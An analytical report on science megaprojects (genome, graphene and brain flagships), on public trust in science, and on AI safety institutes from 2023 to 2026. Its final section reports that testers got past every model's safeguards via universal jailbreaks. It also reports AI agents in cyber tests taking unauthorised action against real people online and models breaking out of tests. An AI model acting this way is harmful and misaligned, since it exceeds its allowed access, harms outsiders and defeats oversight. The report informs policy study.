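Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project in the late 1980s. They thought it would take money from small research grants, and that reading every base was wasteful when most of the DNA had no known function. In 1988 a National Research Council panel that included some of the sceptics recommended drawing maps first, studying simpler organisms alongside humans and improving the machines before doing most of the sequencing. The planners largely followed this advice, so critics had changed the project before it formally began. Critics of the Human Brain Project got comparable changes only after a public revolt.

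No single laboratory controlled the genome money, either. *Chronology*, a timeline of the project's early years, records that by April 1989 Britain and Japan had started their own programmes and the two American agencies had signed an agreement to work together.

In 2014, defenders of the Human Brain Project pointed out that biologists had attacked the genome project too and had been wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project's goals had been well defined and its obstacles mostly technological. This fairly describes the sequencing, though not the medical promises.

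### Medical results and later funding

By 2010, almost no one had yet had the kind of doctor's visit that Collins had imagined. He wrote in *Nature* that year that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Researchers who had followed about 19,000 American women for 12 years found that a score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve on ordinary risk factors as a predictor of heart disease.

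By about 2020 the benefits were larger but uneven. Doctors were using sequencing to diagnose rare diseases, choose some cancer drugs and screen pregnancies for Down syndrome. Treatment of most common diseases had changed much less, and nobody could prevent schizophrenia. In 2019 the physicians Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth argued that genomic medicine had still not delivered what its supporters had promised for public health. Some of the successes are also hard to credit to the project. For example, the drug combination that now helps most cystic fibrosis patients targets the product of a gene that scientists found in 1989, before the project started.

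Governments kept funding genomics despite the overpromising. The budget of NIH's genome institute rose from about $465 million in 2003 to about $660 million in 2023. After inflation, that is a fall of roughly 14 percent, while NIH's total budget grew slightly in real terms. But by 2023 other institutes were also funding a great deal of genomics, so the genome institute's budget understates support for the field. In 2012 Britain launched a project to sequence 100,000 genomes, and in 2015 the United States started a large precision medicine programme. Neither government is likely to have done this if it had stopped believing geneticists.

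One likely reason is that the sequence was useful to biologists whether or not it led to cures. The cost of sequencing a human genome also fell from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 by the late 2010s, so even laboratories with no interest in the medical forecasts had reason to apply for sequencing funds.

### Two flagships with the same funder

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is strong, flexible and an excellent conductor of electricity. Two physicists at the University of Manchester won the 2010 Nobel Prize for their experiments on it. The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) describes the goals of both flagships, which were to take graphene from fundamental science to industrial and societal applications within ten years and to build "a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023". The Commission was still giving a date for the brain model in September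 2014, two months after hundreds of neuroscientists had protested.

The graphene goal was much easier to meet because almost any product could count towards it. Manufacturers were selling sports equipment containing a form of graphene soon after the flagship started.

The EU gave the Human Brain Project and the Graphene Flagship almost the same amount. FLAG-ERA's *State of Play of Flagships* (2017) lists Human Brain Project grants of €89 million, €88 million and €150 million, plus €25 million for computing infrastructure. With the €54 million for the first phase, the total is €406 million, which confirms the lower of the two published figures for the EU's contribution. The Graphene Flagship received grants of the same size for its four main phases and €20 million for a pilot production line, for a total of €401 million.

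Graphene probably fell short of its nominal billion too. A later Commission announcement, reproduced in European Office of Cyprus' *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements*, gave the two flagships' combined budget as €1.2 billion. Subtracting the Human Brain Project's €607 million leaves about €590 million for graphene. The Graphene Flagship's final report, *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration*, presents the billion as reached and probably exceeded, but it does so by counting about €2 billion of public money for graphene research in general. That total includes every EU project with "graphene" in its title or objective, and neuroscience funding counted the same way could easily have passed a billion.

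The Commission also designed the same external governance for both flagships, with a board linking the Commission to each project and shared forums for national funders. But Frégnac and Laurent noted that the graphene project's executive board included the leaders of all its subprojects, whereas three people ran the Human Brain Project.

The choice of coordinator may have mattered too. Chalmers University in Sweden ran the graphene project. The project's director, Jari Kinaret, thought it helped that Chalmers was not already a leading centre for graphene, because otherwise there might have been too much focus on the coordinator. EPFL, which coordinated the Human Brain Project, was already running Markram's Blue Brain Project, and Frégnac considered this a possible conflict of interest. He also criticised the Human Brain Project's spending on administration, originally projected at 7 to 8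 percent of the budget. But the graphene project spent 10 to 11 percent on administration and services in its main phases, so administrative spending probably doesn't explain the difference in reputation.

| | Graphene Flagship | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| EU funding | €401 million | €406 million |
| First executive board | Leaders of all subprojects | Three people |
| Publications | More than 5,400 | 3,137 |
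| Patent applications | 387 | 92 |
| Spin-offs or start-ups | 20 | 12 |

These counts favour graphene, but companies patent new materials far more readily than theories of the brain. The indicators were also not designed for comparison. An outside impact assessment described on CORDIS used a much fuller set of indicators for the Human Brain Project than for graphene. Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues (2017), in *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation*, asked for a common system. Their Commission-appointed panel found research quality less consistent in the Human Brain Project, but thought neither flagship had yet shown it could turn science into innovation.

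### Did graphene keep 60 to 70 percent of its promises?

Frégnac wrote in 2023 that the Graphene Flagship had fulfilled its scientific and technological promises and delivered 60 to 70 percent of the promised applications. He gave the final report as his source, but his wording closely follows an interview with Kinaret in the Flagship's *Chalmers steers Europe's major graphene venture to success* (2023).

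The final report gives a little weaker results. The project met 67 of its 77 scientific and technical objectives (87 percent) and 17 of its 29 "systems-level targets" (59 percent), which are the nearest equivalent to promised applications. The combined figure is 79 percent. Frégnac also repeated Kinaret's statement that the project had produced 13 times as many patent applications as expected and seven times as many publications. The final report gives 3.5 times for patent applications and four times for publications.

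The project's own work package leaders judged whether it had met its targets. The published summary of the European Commission's *Graphene Flagship 10 years assessment* lists spin-offs, patents and more than 100 products, but does not give the share of promises kept. The final report quotes an earlier evaluation for the Commission, according to which the flagship had delivered on its objectives, but the quoted passages give no percentage. The figure of 60 to 70 percent therefore roughly reflects the project's own view and has no official confirmation.

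The list of promises may also have been written later than the project says. The project dates it to a 2013 partnership agreement, but in September 2014 the Commission still expected to sign that agreement in early 2015. If the list was finished that late, the people who wrote it already had a year's experience of what was feasible. Still, unlike the Human Brain Project's assessors, the project published a count of its original promises and admitted to missing some.

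The economic evidence needs even more caution. The main study, which the Graphene Flagship commissioned from the WifOR Institute, estimated that €1.4 billion of investment in graphene would add €5.9 billion to world GDP between 2014 and 2030. WifOR reported in 2023, with much of that period still to come. The flagship has advertised an impact 14.5 times the Commission's investment, but it got that figure by dividing the effect of the whole €1.4 billion by the Commission's €401 million alone. Dividing by the full investment gives about 4.2, or 2.7 counting only the benefit within the EU.

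### The electronics revolution that did not happen

The flagship's original title was "Graphene-driven revolutions in ICT and beyond", and in 2014 the Commission expected major effects on flexible electronics and new logic devices. The project now concedes that the commercial reality is very different from the early hype about semiconductors. A transistor in a logic chip has to switch off, but ordinary graphene never fully stops conducting because it lacks a band gap, a range of energies that electrons cannot have. Physicists knew this long before 2013 and hoped to engineer a way round it, but a revolution in logic chips within ten years was at best a very optimistic forecast.

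Researchers moved to sensors, optical communications and other thin materials that do have a band gap. There was no public revolt over graphene, and its funding continued. The final report puts later EU grants under the flagship's name at about €95 million, compared with €38 million for EBRAINS. The Graphene Flagship's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 126 partners in 14 projects. However, public funding for graphene research in Europe had been growing steadily since 2008, five years before the flagship began, so the project's good reputation can't be the only reason for the funding.

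### Clear goals, shared control or an easier problem

The genome project shows that a field can keep its credibility after a large promise fails. Graphene is a weaker example, because its promise about electronics was less famous and the project had made many others.

It is much harder to say what protected them. Both had goals that outsiders could check along the way, and both shared control more widely than the early Human Brain Project. Seeing a finished map in 1994 could make funders more willing to wait for a medical breakthrough, and having a seat on the board could give subproject leaders less reason to write an open letter.

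But Japan's Fifth Generation project got bad press even though it had measurable goals and ICOT came close to meeting them. One difference is that biologists everywhere used the genome sequence, while hardly anyone outside ICOT used its machines.

The problems also differed in difficulty. In 1990 sequencing was slow and expensive, but it worked. In 2013 physicists could already make graphene and had to work out what to do with it. Nobody knew how to simulate a human brain, or even what a correct simulation would have to include. This difference may explain the projects' goals as well as their results, because managers can't set sensible milestones for something nobody knows how to do. Frégnac thinks graphene succeeded mostly because it was driven by technology and organised as an industrial project, which would not have been an option for a theory of the brain.

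Both successes combined clear goals, shared control and tractable problems, so a comparison of so few cases can't separate the effects of these factors. A better test would be a project that tackled a very hard problem with clear milestones and a broad board from the beginning. The Human Brain Project after 2015 is only a partial substitute. Its broader board and more achievable goals did not end the early disputes, either because the reforms came too late to restore trust or because good governance could not make up for the difficulty of the original promise.

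## Whether broken promises reduce public trust in science

Neuroscientists were still divided over the Human Brain Project years after its early disputes, but they had a direct interest in it. Many writers on scientific hype think that broken promises also cost science the trust of the general public. Caulfield and Ogbogu (2015), in *The commercialization of university-based research*, warned that a loss of public confidence "will most likely doom an affected area of research" or at least set it back badly. Physicists and journalists expressed similar fears in Undark's *Why Do So Many Astronomy Discoveries Fail to Live Up to the Hype?*

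Researchers have warned that broken promises could reduce public trust in science far more often than they have measured the effect. Caulfield and Ogbogu wrote that the risks they listed needed more research. Trinh and Turner (2025), in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*, also worry that hype reduces trust, but they acknowledge that some researchers see little evidence that it does.

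### Trust in a claim, a scientist, a field and science as a whole

People can doubt a particular claim and still trust the scientist who made it, or distrust one field and think well of science in general. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) describes a UK survey in which only 40 percent of people thought the science information they heard was "generally true". Three months later, *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) found that 84 percent of people in Britain had at least some trust in science.

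Public trust in scientists also varies by field and employer. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a survey of 4,262 UK adults in which 63 percent rated their trust in scientists in general at seven or more out of ten. The share was lower for climate scientists (54 percent), government scientists (42 percent) and scientists in private companies (34 percent). In the United States, *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2024) reports that people considered AI scientists less credible than scientists in general. Neither result has an obvious link to broken promises. Trust in climate researchers is more politically divided than trust in researchers in any other field, according to King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026), and the director of the American survey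 attributed the doubts about AI to its mixture of promise and peril.

RAND Europe's *Examining public trust in science* reports that many surveys fail to distinguish between trust in scientists, institutions and the scientific system. They also rarely measure whether people believe a field's forecasts, so they could miss a loss of credibility in that field.

### Fifty years of American surveys

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1973 how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions. If missed goals reduced trust in science, fewer people should answer "a great deal" soon afterwards. The table uses figures from the National Science Board's *Public confidence in institutional leaders, by type of institution* (2020) to compare the last survey before the year of each disappointment with the first survey after that year.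 The final column shows whether confidence in institutions generally was changing.

| Disappointment | Surveys | Science | Medicine | Average of 12 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976: the date for conquering cancer passes | 1975, 1977 | 37% → 41% | 51% → 53% | 25.4% → 31.4% |
| 1986: Bailar and Smith write that the country is losing the war on cancer | 1984, 1987 | 44% → 41% | 51% → 51% | 26.9% → 27.5% |
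| 1997: Bailar and Gornik repeat the verdict | 1996, 1998 | 40% → 40% | 45% → 45% | 22.8% → 23.8% |
| 2010: the year of Collins's imagined genetic check-up | 2008, 2012 | 38% → 41% | 40% → 40% | 22.3% → 22.4% |
| 2015: the date for ending death from cancer passes | 2014, 2016 | 41% → 40% | 37% → 36% | 20.3% → 22.3% |

Confidence in science fell in only two of the five cases, and by no more than three points. Confidence fell more sharply in 1978, by five points for science and seven for medicine. But it fell that year for all 13 institutions on the list, including banks, trade unions and Congress, so the drop may not have been a delayed reaction to the missed 1976 date.

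This test could easily miss a small effect. In most of the surveys, between 1,000 and 2,500 people were asked the question, so a difference of less than about four points between two surveys may be due to chance. Suppose one adult in five notices a project's failure, and one in ten of those people stops having a great deal of confidence in science. The national figure would fall by two points (0.2 × 0.1), which the survey could not reliably detect. If half of those who noticed lost that confidence, the figure would fall by ten points, which would be hard to miss.

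Confidence in medicine fell from 54 percent in 1973 to 37 percent in 2018, while confidence in science rose from 37 to 44 percent. The timing of the decline in medicine doesn't fit disappointment with the War on Cancer, which had promised medical results. Confidence in medicine was still at 52 percent in 1988, twelve years after the program missed its target date, and about two-thirds of the decline came after 1991, when the cancer death rate was falling.

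### The drop after 2020

Up to 2018 there was no general decline in confidence in science to explain, as the Pew Research Center's *Public confidence in scientists has remained stable for decades* pointed out. The drop came later. Raw counts from the General Social Survey, listed in *consci*, show 44 percent of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in 2018, 50 percent in 2021, 39 percent in 2022 and 34 percent in 2024. (The survey switched to phone and web interviews in 2021, so the peak that year may be partly artificial.)

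One cancer promise, made by the private Cancer MoonShot 2020, came due in this period. But a missed medical goal should disappoint people of both parties, and the loss of confidence was almost entirely among Republicans. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 63 percent in December 2021, and was 65 percent in October 2025. Among Democrats, the share was 91 percent in April 2020 and 90 percent in October 2025. AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* also attributes the 2022 drop mainly to Republicans.

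The party gap in trust is older than the pandemic. Schulman and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, found that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Religious people and people without degrees have trusted scientists less throughout, and the gap reversed as these groups moved towards the Republican party. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) also interprets the pandemic figures as part of a long-term polarisation rather than a universal decline.

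Pearson adds two other causes. Between 2020 and 2023 Americans also lost confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials, so some of the fall in trust was not specific to science. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people often object to the regulations that follow from research more than to the research itself.

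Jamieson also thinks that scientists lost some trust during the pandemic because they did not make clear that new research might change their conclusions. If she is right, overconfident claims can reduce public trust in science, at least when the claims affect everyone's daily life, but very few people had as much at stake in whether a computer could simulate a brain.

Recent surveys disagree about whether public support for research spending has fallen. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) found that 77 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to fund research that advances knowledge without immediate benefits, down from more than 90 percent in 2006. Yet in Kennedy and Kikuchi's survey a month later, 84 percent called government investment in research worthwhile, six points more than in 2023. The two surveys asked different questions, and NORC compared a new panel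 of 1,122 people with the General Social Survey, so the change of survey may explain part of the drop it found. NORC also found that support had held fairly steady until 2022, but if decades of missed goals had reduced support, the decline should have started sooner.

### Europe after the Human Brain Project

Trust in science has fallen more in Britain than in the United States. The share of people in Britain with "a lot" of trust in science dropped from 63 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in the survey by Herrick and colleagues. They discuss perceived political and financial influence on scientists as reasons for lost trust. The 2020 figure was probably unusual, because that was the first year of the pandemic. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) reports that trust around the world has since returned to its level before the pandemic, with the largest losses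 among financially insecure people.

The latest survey by Wellcome (2026), a British research charity, covered more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. The interviews took place in 2025, two years after the Human Brain Project ended. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) lists 16 countries where a majority trusted science "a lot", and 12 of them were in Europe. Spain ranked first, at 67.9 percent. These results make a collapse of European trust in science very unlikely, but a ranking from a single year can't rule out a modest decline. Europeans who had never heard of Markram could hardly have lost trust because of him.

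### Bold and cautious wording

Experiments could separate the effect of hype on trust from the effect of politics, which national surveys can't do. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a bold or a cautious version of the same claim, later tell some of them that it had failed, and compare trust across the groups. RAND Europe notes that few experimental or long-term studies give consistent insight into how trust changes.

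Pearson cites some studies in which people found information more trustworthy when it acknowledged uncertainty than when it was overconfident, though she does not say how large the difference was. The result suggests that scientists can be cautious without losing credibility with the public, which weakens one excuse for exaggeration. But the studies concern how readers react to the wording of a single statement, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a ten-year promise fails.

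A closer test would show people a real promise, such as Markram's, tell them what became of it, and then ask separately how much they trust the scientist, neuroscience and science as a whole. Repeating the questions months later would show whether any loss of trust lasted. Even this experiment would only measure how people react when told about a failure, which many people outside the laboratory would never hear about.

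### Stem cells and gene therapy

Stem cell research is a good field in which to look for damage to public trust because its supporters have long promised cures. Trinh and Turner report that few stem cell therapies have reached routine clinical use and many products still lack convincing evidence that they are safe and effective.

In 2013, stem cell research was growing about twice as fast as the world average for all research, despite unmet promises. Trinh and Turner describe its funding as highly competitive and unpredictable, but they don't show that funders cut it because of hype. Moral disputes over some stem cell research could also make its funding unpredictable. In a small Canadian survey that Caulfield and Ogbogu cite, 76 percent of people in the field agreed that pressure to commercialise could affect public trust in their research or its funding. The survey reports the concerns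 of people in the field, and the public may see things differently.

The harm hype does to patients is easier to see than its effect on public trust. Businesses around the world sell unproven stem cell treatments directly to the public, and by 2015 this market was growing despite evidence of serious health and financial risks. The US Food and Drug Administration had to go to court to stop some of them. Caulfield and Ogbogu were unsure how far the pressure for quick results had created the market, but Trinh and Turner think hype provides a favourable environment for fraud. People who pay for these treatments have too much faith in stem cells, so hype can hurt patients badly while surveys continue to show high trust.

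When studies have found a loss of public trust in this kind of research, the cause was usually commercial involvement. An Australian study concluded that public trust in stem cell research suffers when scientists do it in private organisations with private money, regardless of the source of the cells. In a study of more than 1,000 people in Alberta, trust in university research on human tissue fell quickly if there were ties to industry. Both results fit the low British score for scientists in private companies. Public money does not guarantee trust either, since government scientists scored only a little better.

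In a more extreme case from 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, whose rare metabolic disorder was under control with medication, volunteered for an early gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died within days. Yarborough (2025), in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*, describes the consequences. The lead investigator faced five years of restrictions on clinical research. The university, which had a large financial stake in the company developing the therapy, paid the government more than $500,000, and federal agencies tightened their supervision of gene therapy trials.

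More than ten years after Gelsinger's death, his father said, "I never will trust the system again". But national confidence in science went from 40 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2000, and confidence in medicine went from 45 to 44 percent. The people most affected can lose all trust in research without a visible change in the national figures. The death was more a failure of safety and oversight than a broken promise, so if anything it should have damaged trust more than a missed deadline would.

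Yarborough thinks scientists pay attention to public trust mainly when a scandal threatens it. He distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from trustworthiness, because people may trust research that doesn't deserve it. Steady survey figures are therefore a poor defence of overpromising, even if they show that the public hasn't punished it.

### Promotional language

Trinh and Turner cite studies that found promotional phrases such as "cutting-edge" and "paradigm-shifting" have become more frequent in grant applications and research papers. This suggests that researchers don't regularly lose money or standing for exaggerating, since they should have become more careful if they did. Trinh and Turner blame the reward system, in which tenure depends on grants and publications in prestigious journals, and some medical researchers have to raise part or all of their own salary.

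Word counts are indirect evidence, because writing fashions change and some work really is new. Still, the trend suggests that the incentive to exaggerate hasn't weakened. Hype could still be harmful, because an applicant who wins a grant by exaggerating keeps all the money, while the whole field shares any later loss of credibility.

*Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared scientific papers from 1996 to 2024 with the matching press releases and newspaper articles, and found more frequent speculation and promises in the press releases and articles than in the papers. Outright promises that scientists would detect life were rare. In the articles, speculation and promises often appeared in the journalist's own words, but also in quotations from the scientists who had done the work, so journalists were not solely to blame.

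### Whether the public notices

The main alternative to the warnings about public trust is that most people forget failed promises or never hear about them, and that overpromising mainly damages a field's credibility with funders and other scientists. For example, in August 1996 a team that included NASA scientists announced possible fossils of micro-organisms in a Martian meteorite. Within a week NASA had counted more than a thousand stories on American television. Scientists eventually concluded that the rock probably contained no fossils, but the journalist Charles Seife told Undark that the story had "quietly faded away".

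The failed meteorite claim even helped its field. Albergaria and colleagues explain that the publicity created political momentum for astrobiology at NASA, which opened an astrobiology institute in 1998. Confidence in science was 40 percent in both 1996 and 1998. However, the meteorite claim was about a discovery, and a promise to cure a disease by a set date should be easier to remember. Television viewers heard in 1975 that the War on Cancer had achieved little for its money, yet confidence in science and medicine was no lower in 1977 than in 1975.

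The evidence therefore suggests that megaprojects' broken promises do little to reduce general public trust in science. The evidence against a large effect is fairly strong in the United States, where surveys cover five decades and the one big drop in trust is better explained by other causes. It is weaker in Europe. The evidence does not rule out small effects or a loss of belief in a particular field's forecasts.

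There is less support for the idea that broken promises instead reduce trust among funders and colleagues. The Human Brain Project did divide neuroscientists, and DARPA was warier of AI during the AI winter because of the field's record, but Congress kept funding cancer research despite repeatedly missed goals.

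## Public AI safety and evaluation programmes, 2023 to 2026

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave, especially where they could cause harm. Until 2023, most of this testing took place inside the companies that built the most advanced systems. Governments then began setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test these systems and study their risks. Britain launched the first on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week.

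It is too early to judge the institutes as the press judged the War on Cancer or the Fifth Generation project, but they depend on credibility more directly than either. A cancer laboratory can still discover a drug if nobody believes its forecasts, whereas an institute's main job is to assess other people's products, and its assessments are of little use if ministers, companies and the public don't believe them.

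### What Britain promised

The British government described its institute in two documents and made the larger promises in a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It said the institute would test new models, including open-source ones, before and after release. The institute would also study every risk from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI completely, and it would stop developers "marking their own homework". The British people would have "peace of mind" that they could safely enjoy the benefits of AI.

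The UK government's policy paper for Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was much more cautious. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would not regulate companies, take responsibility for their release decisions or label any system "safe". The paper warned that evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do or show that its safeguards work. The government expected evaluations to help governments and companies make better decisions and to give early warning of some of the worst risks.

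The War on Cancer began with a similar split, between an Act that promised little and a campaign that promised a cure. (In her foreword to the policy paper, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan even hoped that AI might open the door to "a world without cancer", though she did not make this the institute's job.)

"Peace of mind" is the hardest of these promises to defend. The government conceded in its policy paper that companies could build powerful systems faster than anyone could make them safe, so by its own evidence this was an overpromise. Promising to test models before release was reasonable, since testing required skilled staff and the companies' cooperation but no scientific breakthrough.

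The mission to minimise surprise has a different weakness. It has no deadline or measure of success, and nobody can count the surprises that did not happen. As with Japan's Real World Computing programme, it would be hard to measure how far the institute had fallen short. One dramatic surprise could still make the institute look like a failure, however many others it had prevented.

The institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had received an initial £100 million. According to the policy paper, this was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. The government promised to keep funding the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much. It also gave the institute priority access to a network of public supercomputers. On these terms, the programme is probably large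 and long enough to count as a science megaproject.

### What the UK institute found

The AI Security Institute, which the government renamed in February 2025, studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its studies covered subjects including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The institute describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

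The report's best-known result concerns safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. They also measured how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

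If the earlier model took ten minutes, a 40-fold increase would bring the later one to just under seven hours. That is long enough to be a real obstacle to a casual attacker, but only a small one to a criminal group with a month to spare. The press release's phrase "huge strides" fairly describes the trend but could mislead someone who wants to know whether the safeguards hold. The same sentence also said that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies.

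The institute publishes its findings, and according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies also use the results to strengthen their safeguards. This is useful, but it makes later results harder to interpret, because a company that has fixed the weaknesses the institute found may still have others that the institute did not look for.

The AI Security Institute has been frank about the limits of its methods. In its founding paper, it said there might be "fundamental limitations" in how well any evaluation can assess risk, including the tendency of testers to underestimate a system's abilities. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Even after a long run of clean results, rare failures remain possible. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming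 harder to monitor* reported that AI systems are losing some of the properties that allow people to oversee them.

The institute was blunter in a letter it wrote in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the institute's statement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute had found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree an accord on AI in 2027, when Britain hosts their summit.

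Three years after the government offered the public peace of mind, its own institute told it that nobody could promise that. This at least suggests that the institute's scientists felt free to report bad news.

### Access by invitation

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access". The policy paper expressed the hope that they would extend this access to the institute, so that its staff could carry out "unhindered" evaluations. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the Bletchley summit, names ten developers that took part, including Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, along with ten national governments and the European Union.

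The leading companies mostly seem to have cooperated. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in evidence to Parliament that the institute had early access to recent "core frontier models" from leading developers such as Google DeepMind. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports his evidence and adds that Britain had still not announced any plan to make pre-release testing compulsory.

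The launch promise covered more than core models from cooperative companies. The press release specifically included open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The institute can test these as soon as they are released, but by then the developer cannot withdraw them. Many of the best come from China, and a British institute has no power to demand access before release.

A company may be unable to keep its promises even if it wants to. In the same Lords debate, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A British tester's access therefore depends on the American government as well as the company.

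In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise whose work had been "invaluable". But it pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or stop its release.

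### The promise of a law

The government had once promised to close part of this gap. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers agreed that Britain needed an AI-specific law. They said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and would give the institute a basis in law.

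The government's later answers were much vaguer. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords a similar answer in October when asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. By September 2026 the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", according to a letter from Narayan (2026). Two months later, the MPs' report found that the country still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

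This is the clearest case of a British promise that lapsed, and it has little to do with science. A government can publish a consultation if it wants to, whereas nobody could have cured cancer by 1976 just by deciding to. The institute's scientists did not make the promise and could not have kept it, but they may still suffer the consequences if a company one day refuses them access to a model.

The institute has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. He wrote that this was not how the committee expected public institutions to behave (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The timing was poor because the institute was dealing with a serious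 incident of its own that summer.

### From safety to security

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

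The founding paper had used "AI security" differently, to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, and "AI safety" to mean preventing every kind of harm from AI. Social harms had been one of the institute's four original priorities, and the paper mentioned biased outputs, damage to democracy and discrimination. None of these appears among Kyle's examples. Most of the other work survived, including work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so the change was more a narrowing of the original promise than a breach of it.

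AI Now, an American research organisation critical of the big technology companies, objected to the institute's direction. It took the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence, and warned that the systems' weaknesses made them a risk to national security. A tester that works closely with a customer for the product has a possible conflict of interest, although defence scientists also know things about weapons that no civilian evaluator could find out.

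### When a test became an incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* says that staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

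The report came out a week later. The AI Security Institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and said it would not restart them until it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most evaluations, with more security work to come.

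The summer's events were embarrassing for an organisation whose mission is to prevent surprise. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, so the failure was not limited to government. The institute handled the bad news well compared with the megaprojects. It named the conditions it had to meet and reported on each one two months later. However, the evidence that it met them is its own account, which outsiders cannot easily check.

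The incident also makes one launch promise look harder to keep than it did in 2023. Testing a system realistically means giving it some of the freedom it would have in use, which is riskier the more capable the system is. An institute that limits that freedom to reduce the risk may miss a dangerous ability and warn of it too late.

### America, Europe and the network

At the British launch, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep". Congress allowed the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), up to $10 million for 2024, about a tenth of what Britain had put into its Taskforce. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release.

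The two institutes worked together for a time. In late 2024 they published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and cautioned that the findings were preliminary.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was to be the industry's main government contact for testing and to assess both American and foreign systems. That September it reported that models from China's DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. The findings may well be right, but a body that promotes American innovation and also publishes comparisons favouring American products will find it harder to persuade foreigners that it is neutral.

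The European Union, by contrast, started with a law. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The Act allows the office to demand access to a model and test it, and sets fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers are due to start in August 2026. In 2025 the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million for technical help with the work.

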